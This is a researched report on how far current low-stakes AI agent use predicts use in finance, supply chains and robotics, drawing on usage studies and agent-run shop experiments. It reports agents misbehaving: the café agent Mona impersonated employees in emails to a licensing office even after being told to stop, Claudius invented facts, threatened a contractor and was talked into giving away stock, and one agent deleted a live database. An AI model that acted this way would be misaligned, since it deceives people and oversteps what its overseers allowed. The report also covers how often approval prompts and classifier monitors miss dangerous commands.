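# How far early low-stakes AI agent deployments predict later use in high-stakes domains

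## What is being predicted, and what makes a use high-stakes

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, placing orders or sending messages. Agents are now used mostly where mistakes do little harm, especially in software development, where a programmer can usually test the result and undo an error. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of traffic to the company's Claude models. Many people use this early pattern to predict what will happen in finance, supply chains and robotics, where a mistake can do far more harm. Their forecast combines three claims: firms in those fields will adopt agents, they will let agents act without asking first, and the agents will behave there as they do now.

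### Agents and autonomy

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses a much narrower definition, covering only AI models that direct their own work by planning a step, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is done. Such an agent has four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach. A firm that moves an agent from a coding product to a warehouse may keep the model but change the harness, tools and environment.

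Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without human direction or approval. It depends on the deployment as much as on the model, since users differ in how closely they supervise and products differ in how often they ask for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice. It holds the model, tools and task constant and varies only the role of the user, who may operate the agent, collaborate with it, advise it, approve its actions or observe it. Autonomy is also distinct from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each step, and an agent that runs all day unsupervised has a great deal even if it can only call a calculator. Most tests of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics. A high score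 may therefore show little more than that a model is good at the benchmark's tasks.

The stakes of an action are how much harm it could do if it is wrong, and they vary separately from autonomy. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Routine automated checks on the health of a computer system scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are a model's rough judgements, useful mainly for comparing actions, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but the differences are large enough to support the distinction.

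Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk grows as people hand over more control. That is compatible with the sodium example, because risk combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists autonomy as a factor in likelihood and reversibility as a factor in impact. More freedom makes an agent less predictable, while the harm from a wrong action depends mostly on what the action is. But autonomy also affects impact, because taking the human out removes somebody who might have caught a mistake early, and a mistake that runs for longer usually does more harm.

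### The parts of stakes

Stakes have four parts: the size of the loss, whether it can be reversed, how far it spreads, and how long it takes someone to notice. Most of these appear in Article 7(2) of the EU's AI Act (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), which lists what the European Commission should weigh when it considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list. The criteria include the intensity of the possible harm, its ability to affect many people, and how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. How autonomously the AI system acts is a separate criterion.

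Time to detection can affect every factor on that list, although it is not listed itself. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. If the user had noticed within an hour, the mistake might have cost nothing. Delay also lets losses too small to worry anyone add up to large ones. If an agent overpays 1,000 invoices an hour by $20 each and nobody notices for a day, the firm loses $480,000.

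Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, includes this delay in his definition of low stakes. In *Low stakes alignment*, the stakes are low when no handful of decisions matters much by itself, so only the system's average behaviour over a long time is important. The largest difference one decision can make is ρ, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on what has happened. The system can therefore do at most ρk damage before a correction. Christiano's goal is a system whose total shortfall against an ideal one, over T decisions, stays within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision then stays within a constant multiple of ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows, so early mistakes matter less and less to the average. If one decision can lose everything the owner has, this guarantee is worthless, because that decision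 can come before the first correction.

Suppose a café uses an agent to reorder paper cups. The agent reads the stock count, estimates the coming week's use and orders from a supplier. A group of hospitals uses the same agent, with the same model and code, to reorder insulin. In both places, the agent orders a tenth of the right amount.

| | Paper cups for a café | Insulin for a hospital group |
|---|---|---|
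| Size of loss | Some lost sales | Patients miss doses, and some could die |
| Reversibility | Staff buy cups from a nearby shop | A late delivery refills the shelf but does not undo the harm |
| Spread | One counter | Every hospital that orders through the agent |
| Time to detection | A barista sees the stack running low | Possibly not until a ward runs short |

The stakes depend on both the action and its surroundings, including the buffers and checks that other people have put there. The agent is no less reliable in the hospitals than in the café, but the same mistake has worse consequences there. Even so, not every mistake in an insulin order is dangerous. If the agent orders ten times too much, the hospitals lose money and refrigerator space. If they hold a month's reserve and a pharmacist counts it every week, even an order that is too small is only an inconvenience that someone fixes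 by phone.

### Stakes belong to actions, not industries

The name of an industry is therefore a poor guide to stakes. If a coding assistant at a bank tidies the code of an internal reporting tool, tests will expose most mistakes and a programmer can restore the old version. The stakes are much higher if the same assistant edits the code that releases payments. IMDA describes a case in between. At Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, agents read customers' tax filings, property documents and dividend statements and draft a memo on where each customer's wealth came from. The agents make no credit or onboarding decisions, and human reviewers validate the memo. An error that a reviewer catches takes some time to correct, but one that the reviewer misses could do more harm.

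Software is the opposite case. In April 2026, a coding agent misread a routine task at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and deleted the live database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) adds that the cloud provider's interface wiped the backups once the main database was deleted. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, the same command would have caused only a brief disruption. The loss also affected the rental firms that depended on the data, whether or not they used agents themselves.

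Some firms already sort work by action. Dayos, an enterprise software company in IMDA's collection of cases, did this within a single department. It scored each type of internal IT request on how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes and the release of new code to live systems.

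The AI Act makes a similar allowance. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in a listed high-risk area can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm and, for example, only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people don't qualify. The exemption may be hard to use for agents, since the law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as exempting only components that are genuinely separable from the high-risk purpose and do not contribute to it.

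Steps that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful result. *Agentic Accountability*, a proposal for matching human oversight to individual actions, calls this problem "tier laundering". For example, an agent might reset a password and then grant an access request, which are both routine actions but together let an outsider into the payroll system. Judging stakes by action therefore requires looking at sequences of actions as well as single ones.

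### Expected loss, and what an average hides

The usual way to compare a frequent small error with a rare large one is expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its severity. Where several things can go wrong, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, adds up the products:

E(d) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Expected loss is the sum of each scenario's probability, p, multiplied by the damage it does, d. An agent that errs in 1% of its actions, at $20 an error, has an expected loss of $0.20 per action. An agent that errs in 0.01% of its actions, at $10 million an error, has an expected loss of $1,000 per action. The second agent errs one-hundredth as often, but its expected loss is 5,000 times as large. Its error rate would have to fall to one in 50 million to bring its expected loss down to $0.20.

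A low error rate in low-stakes work does not show that an agent is acceptable for high-stakes work. Average loss is also an incomplete measure of risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever their products match. They define risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. The list can be plotted as a curve that gives, for every size of loss, the chance of losing at least that much. In their view, the risk is the whole curve, and the mean is only one fact about it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the whole distribution of outcomes.

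Suppose two firms each have $5 million in capital and earn $1,500 from every action their agents take, before losses. At the first firm, each action has a 1% chance of losing $100,000. At the second, each has a 0.01% chance of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $1,000 per action at both, which leaves an average profit of $500. Over 1,000 actions, the first firm can expect about ten losses, which its earnings will normally cover and which give it many chances to learn why they happen. If errors are independent, the second firm has roughly a 90% chance of no losses and a profit of $1.5 million. But it has nearly a 10% chance of at least one loss, which would exceed its capital and earnings combined and bankrupt it before later profits could make up the difference.

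Christiano's definition of low stakes marks the same boundary, in that an average is a sufficient guide only where no small number of decisions matters much. The list of scenarios is also never complete, so Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding an "other" category with its own probability. Someone assessing PocketOS beforehand might well have listed "agent deletes the database", written "restore from backup" beside it, and estimated a small loss.

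### Three predictions in one

The forecast about finance, supply chains and robotics covers the presence, authority and behaviour of agents. Presence is whether people use agents in a field at all. Authority is what an agent may do there without a human approving the action first. Behaviour is how the agent acts and fails in use. Evidence for one of these is often presented as evidence for the others, but it usually doesn't support them.

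Bank of Singapore uses agents but gives them almost no authority. A survey that counted banks using agents would count it alongside a bank whose agents moved money unsupervised. Greater capability does not by itself give an agent more authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can technically do separately from how much autonomy its owner allows, and the first rating informs the second but does not determine it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) reports that organisations can increasingly describe what their agents can do, but often have no consistent way to decide what to authorise. An agent could perform very well and still have to wait for a signature because the law requires one, or because checking its work takes an expert as long as doing it.

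An agent's authority is not proof that it behaves well. A manager may stop reviewing an agent's orders because the agent has earned trust, or because reviewing them was tedious. Good behaviour under supervision is also limited evidence of how an agent would behave without it. If an engineer approves each fix and quietly rejects the bad ones, the clean record is partly the engineer's work, and the final results don't show how the agent would have done alone.

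The way firms choose their first uses makes the inference even harder. The World Economic Forum sensibly advises organisations to begin with work where errors have small consequences and people can reverse them, so the early record comes largely from tasks that firms picked because failure would do little harm. That record may contain millions of actions but very few that could ruin a firm or injure a patient.

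## Where agents are used now and how much they are allowed to do

Much of the public data on what agents do comes from the companies that supply them, since they can see the traffic. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic used two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same job, so it analysed each call separately. The second source was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it can follow a session from start to finish. Anthropic can learn much more from these sessions about how people supervise an agent, but nearly all of them involve programming.

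### What the tool calls were for

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. Claude also used the context of each call to classify the checks on the agent. By its classification, 80% of calls had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% had some human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so an irreversible action may do very little harm.

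Most actions scored low for risk on the ten-point scale, while autonomy varied widely. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. That risk score is surprisingly low if the money was real, but Anthropic cannot tell whether any trades went through. One of the riskiest groups, calls that hid code in software to steal access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, which it could not separate from real use.

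Counting calls instead of jobs also overstates coding's share of agent use, because a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job, while an agent that books a restaurant may need three calls. The same method can understate how many jobs involve an irreversible action. If an agent makes 99 harmless calls to prepare each payment and one call to send it, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes an irreversible action.

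The figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, as it might when an agent was moderating a message one person had written to another. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. The study also leaves out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, which could easily include an unusual high-stakes use.

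### How people supervise agents

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

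That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also probably different from people who stop at ten, so the trend may partly reflect differences between users. On the API, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude partly made up for this on the most complex tasks, where it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones and more often than users interrupted it. However, it may not have stopped at the right moments.

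Later evidence suggests that approving each action was a weak check. Anthropic has since switched users on most of its plans to an automatic mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports Anthropic's reasons in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, so they did use their judgement on broader questions.

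Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, while the automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful on their own computers, but the gap is very large. The automatic mode still let through about one dangerous command in nine, which would be a poor result in a setting where a single command could empty a bank account.

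People may defer to an agent even when they make the final choice themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Checking everything more carefully would also take a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. We can therefore infer from the 73% figure that a human was probably somewhere in the process, but not that the human made the decision.

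### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its first piece of evidence is that the longest turns in Claude Code grew longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic reasons that each release should have produced a jump if capability alone set the length of turns, and concludes that users were partly catching up with what existing models could do.

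The second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models improved over the same period, so this does not show that staff could have intervened less in August. Claude also decided which sessions counted as successes.

Anthropic compares its figures with an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable, and its reasons seriously weaken the case for reading the gap as unused autonomy.

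METR's number measures how long the task would take a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran. An agent that did five hours of human work in 30 minutes would be at the limit METR found, but its 30-minute run would look far below that limit. METR's tests also had no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas Claude Code sessions include interruptions from users and questions from Claude. A 50% success rate is a reasonable way to compare models but a strange standard for deciding whether to leave one unsupervised. Someone who handed over ten such tasks should expect about five failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily they can spot the failures and try again.

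Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) provides better support for part of the claim. It rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself, and the rating was higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products for 26 of 31 types of output. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. A rating gap of 0.26 points remained when both sides used Sonnet-class models, so the choice of model does not explain all of the difference.

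There is good evidence that, at least in software, people could give agents more autonomy without waiting for better models. There is much less evidence that agents would handle that autonomy well, and almost none for work where failures have serious consequences. This distinction matters when forecasting how much authority agents will be given, because a supplier can change a default setting for many users at once.

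### Other suppliers and practitioners

Anthropic's data cover only its own customers, but software also ranks first in other sources. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software and data. Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads, so adoption in these fields lags behind development. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because most come from developers trying tools out. On Smithery, a registry that counts how often tools are used, software and IT accounted for 80% of uses.

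Stein also gathers figures from other platforms. Programming made up 58% of the tokens (the chunks of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many suppliers. On Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, computing and mathematical work made up only about 30% of queries. A browser is also useful for shopping and travel, so the mix of tasks depends on the kind of product.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for finance. It draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use, and on 20 case studies based on interviews. Of the 69 deployed systems with a stated field, 48% served technology and 44% served finance and banking, with some counted in both.

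| Source | What it counts | Share for software or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool calls on one supplier's API | Nearly 50% |
| OpenRouter, in Stein | Tokens | 58% |
| Comet, in Stein | Queries | About 30% |
| MCP tools, in Stein | Downloads | 90% |
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems, some in several fields | 48% |

Finance can have 44% of systems in the survey but only a few percent of tool calls in the other study because the survey counts each system once, however much it is used. A bank's agent that runs twice a day counts the same as a coding tool with a million users. The survey probably also overrepresents the researchers' professional networks, and some of the researchers work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The survey is good evidence that agents are used in finance, but not that they do a large share of its work.

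These agents also had little authority. In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Of the 20 cases, 16 followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. One agent helps clinicians get insurance approval by checking coverage, medical necessity and risks, always in that order. Another investigates faults in computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the systems. Only one agent could explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment. Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately gave up capability to keep their agents reliable.

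### What changed during 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have repeated its risk scoring since February, so there is no direct measure of whether the share of risky use has risen. The evidence on non-software use is better, but mixed.

Coding made up about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's API in the 2025 figures reported in eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Its share grew at first, between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Some of that growth came from coding that moved from the chat product, and Claude Code splits its work into many small calls, which inflates the count.

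Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, grew faster outside coding than within it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers using Codex in early June was 137 times its August 2025 level among individual users and 189 times among users in organisations. Large multiples are easier to reach from a small base, and software was still the largest category of work. Of people who used either ChatGPT or Codex, 17.3% of those in organisations had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with under 1% of individual users.

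Codex users also gave it longer tasks over time. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users in a small sample made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the requests, and the estimates do not measure how often Codex succeeded.

Agents can take on riskier work even when they are still used only for software. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people did more to deploy and run code, analyze data and write documents. Running code is often harmless, but deploying it to a live system can affect customers immediately. In the February study, releasing fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 for risk, well above most of the traffic.

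Stein separates tools that only read or analyse information from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general tools that operate a browser or a computer. A browser tool can fill in a harmless form or buy something expensive, so its download count is weak evidence of the stakes.

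The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 34-fold. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payments probably did not become a larger share of what was available. Tools for high-stakes occupations tended to cover the safer parts of the job, such as processing medical images but not authorising prescriptions.

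Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, studied AI use by businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card provider. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Weekend use should have grown if agents were increasingly working without people, so Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. One reader objected that an agent answering customer requests with no human involved would also be busiest on weekdays, when the requests arrive. To settle the question, researchers would need to know who started each run and who acted on the result.

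## What shops and cafés run by agents have shown

In a few experiments, researchers have put an agent in charge of a whole business for weeks or months. The agent had to choose products, order stock, set prices and deal with the results of its earlier decisions. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, helped run most of these experiments. The stakes were low because the owners could afford to lose the money they put in, but the agents had more freedom than most agents in commercial use.

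### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, choose products, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing.

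The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came after it bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Claudius also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. It replied that it would keep the request in mind. It was better at finding suppliers of unusual goods, and it refused requests for harmful items.

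A second report in December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a steadier business in which weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Claudius had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had also added a customer database, a web browser, reminders, new instructions and two more agents, and it kept adjusting the setup throughout. Anthropic reported no comparison of the old model with the new tools, or of the new models with the old tools, so the effect of the newer models can't be separated from that of the other changes.

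Some of the changes probably helped regardless of which model ran the shop. The new inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, so Claudius no longer had to look up the cost before quoting a price. Payment links let it collect the money before it placed an order. It also had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering the customer, a procedure Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. A better model may follow such a procedure more reliably, but any shop could give a new employee the same kind of checklist.

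Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius. A third agent, which made branded merchandise, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

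Even in phase two, Anthropic withheld a payment tool from Claudius so that it would always check with a human before buying. The shop's improved results therefore came with a human approving its purchases, and they provide little evidence of how it would have done if Claudius had controlled the bank account.

Anthropic's Project Deal (April 2026) gave Claude a different commercial job, trading on people's behalf. That tests how well an agent bargains, but not whether it can manage stock, staff and records for months, where the agents in the next two experiments had most of their trouble.

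### The Stockholm café and the San Francisco shop

Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. One was a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona that initially ran on Google's Gemini. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions from Mona over Slack.

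After about a month, the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), so the early loss was not alarming by itself.

By June, Mona was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit that month, when a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left of an original 300,000 (about $28,000), a loss of 93.8% in under three months. Earlier reports gave a smaller starting budget, but the café had clearly lost most of its money on either figure. It lost another 715 kronor on the morning of the visit. A barista said the new model checked the stock much more closely, down to the box. Even so, most of the menu was unavailable that day.

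GPT-5.5 took over Gemini's café, suppliers and losses, so comparing the two models' results would be unfair. The café has not recovered since the change. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The other business was Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened about two weeks before the café and sells books, candles, prints and games. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the setup. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000, a corporate card and internet access to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Unlike Claudius, it could spend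 money directly.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They were right, as the shop had made sales but no profit by August. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGATE reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

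Nobody ran a similar café or shop under a human manager for comparison. New cafés often lose money in their first months, and a human might also have struggled to sell candles and board games on that street, so we can't tell from the losses how much worse the agents were than people. The individual mistakes are more informative, because we can often see what caused them and whether a competent person would have made them.

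### How the agents failed

Many of the mistakes began with memory failures. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an agent that works for months has to save older information and find it again when needed. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended dismissing the employee, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

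The café had the same problem under GPT-5.5, when Mona booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. Claudius also had substantial difficulty with memory in 2025, so newer models have not eliminated the problem. Their memory may still have improved, since an agent with a better memory can fail just as often if it has more to remember. Claudius had to keep track of one fridge for a month, whereas Luna had to keep track of employees, a lease and several months of records.

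Forgetting also explains some of the over-ordering. While running on Gemini, Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying that Mona forgot what it had bought once an old order dropped out of it. But memory can't explain all of the strange purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. In these cases, Mona seems not to have understood how the kitchen worked.

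In San Francisco, Luna ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It is unclear whether newer models order better. Under GPT-5.5, the visible problem at the café was too little stock, but that was seen on one visit, when the business had almost run out of money. The model also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without accounting for the locked door and the driver's lack of a key. These mistakes mostly affected the café itself, whereas a bad order in a supply chain can mislead other firms about how much to produce.

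Claudius's tendency to give in to persuasion decreased the most, at least with honest customers. In phase one, it gave discount codes to anyone who argued for them and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. In phase two, it usually kept a profit margin, partly because its prompts were better and partly because customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.

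Determined customers could still manipulate Claudius. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted this claim, mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should get the job, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now in charge. Anthropic's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic also lent the system to Wall Street Journal reporters, who talked it into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot. Anthropic suspects that much of this comes from training models to be helpful, which makes them treat a customer as a friend to please.

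The agents also invented facts. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It later invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out what triggered this.

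The 2026 businesses have produced nothing quite so strange, but agents still make things up. Moneywise describes an NBC interview in which Luna explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea for the shop, which does not sell tea. Luna admitted the mistake by email within minutes of the call, which is better than Claudius usually managed, but a correction is only useful if it arrives before someone acts on the claim. An agent that makes things up is also an unreliable source on how independently it works. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna states that it makes most of its daily decisions without human input. That may well be true, but a log kept by someone else would be better evidence.

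Other mistakes came from ignorance of the law. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance. Cash replied enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent accounted for a 1958 US law that bans onion futures, and they cancelled the plan only when another employee told them about it. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

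The café did better on this point. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona dealt with Swedish permits and that the business passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities. However, Andon Labs legally employed all the staff, which probably made the inspection easier to pass.

An agent may know a rule and still break it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona, the café's AI agent, wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did so again under a different colleague's name. Mona may have forgotten the instruction, given its limited memory. Still, the first email was deliberate deception, which more legal knowledge would not have prevented. Deception deserves separate attention from innocent mistakes, because better models could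 make fewer mistakes and still deceive people when it is useful.

### Whether the simulations predicted the shops

Andon Labs ran this test in simulation before it opened any shops. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending machine business, and its score is the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year and averages each model's score over five runs. The model has to handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and even the best models earn only a small fraction of that.

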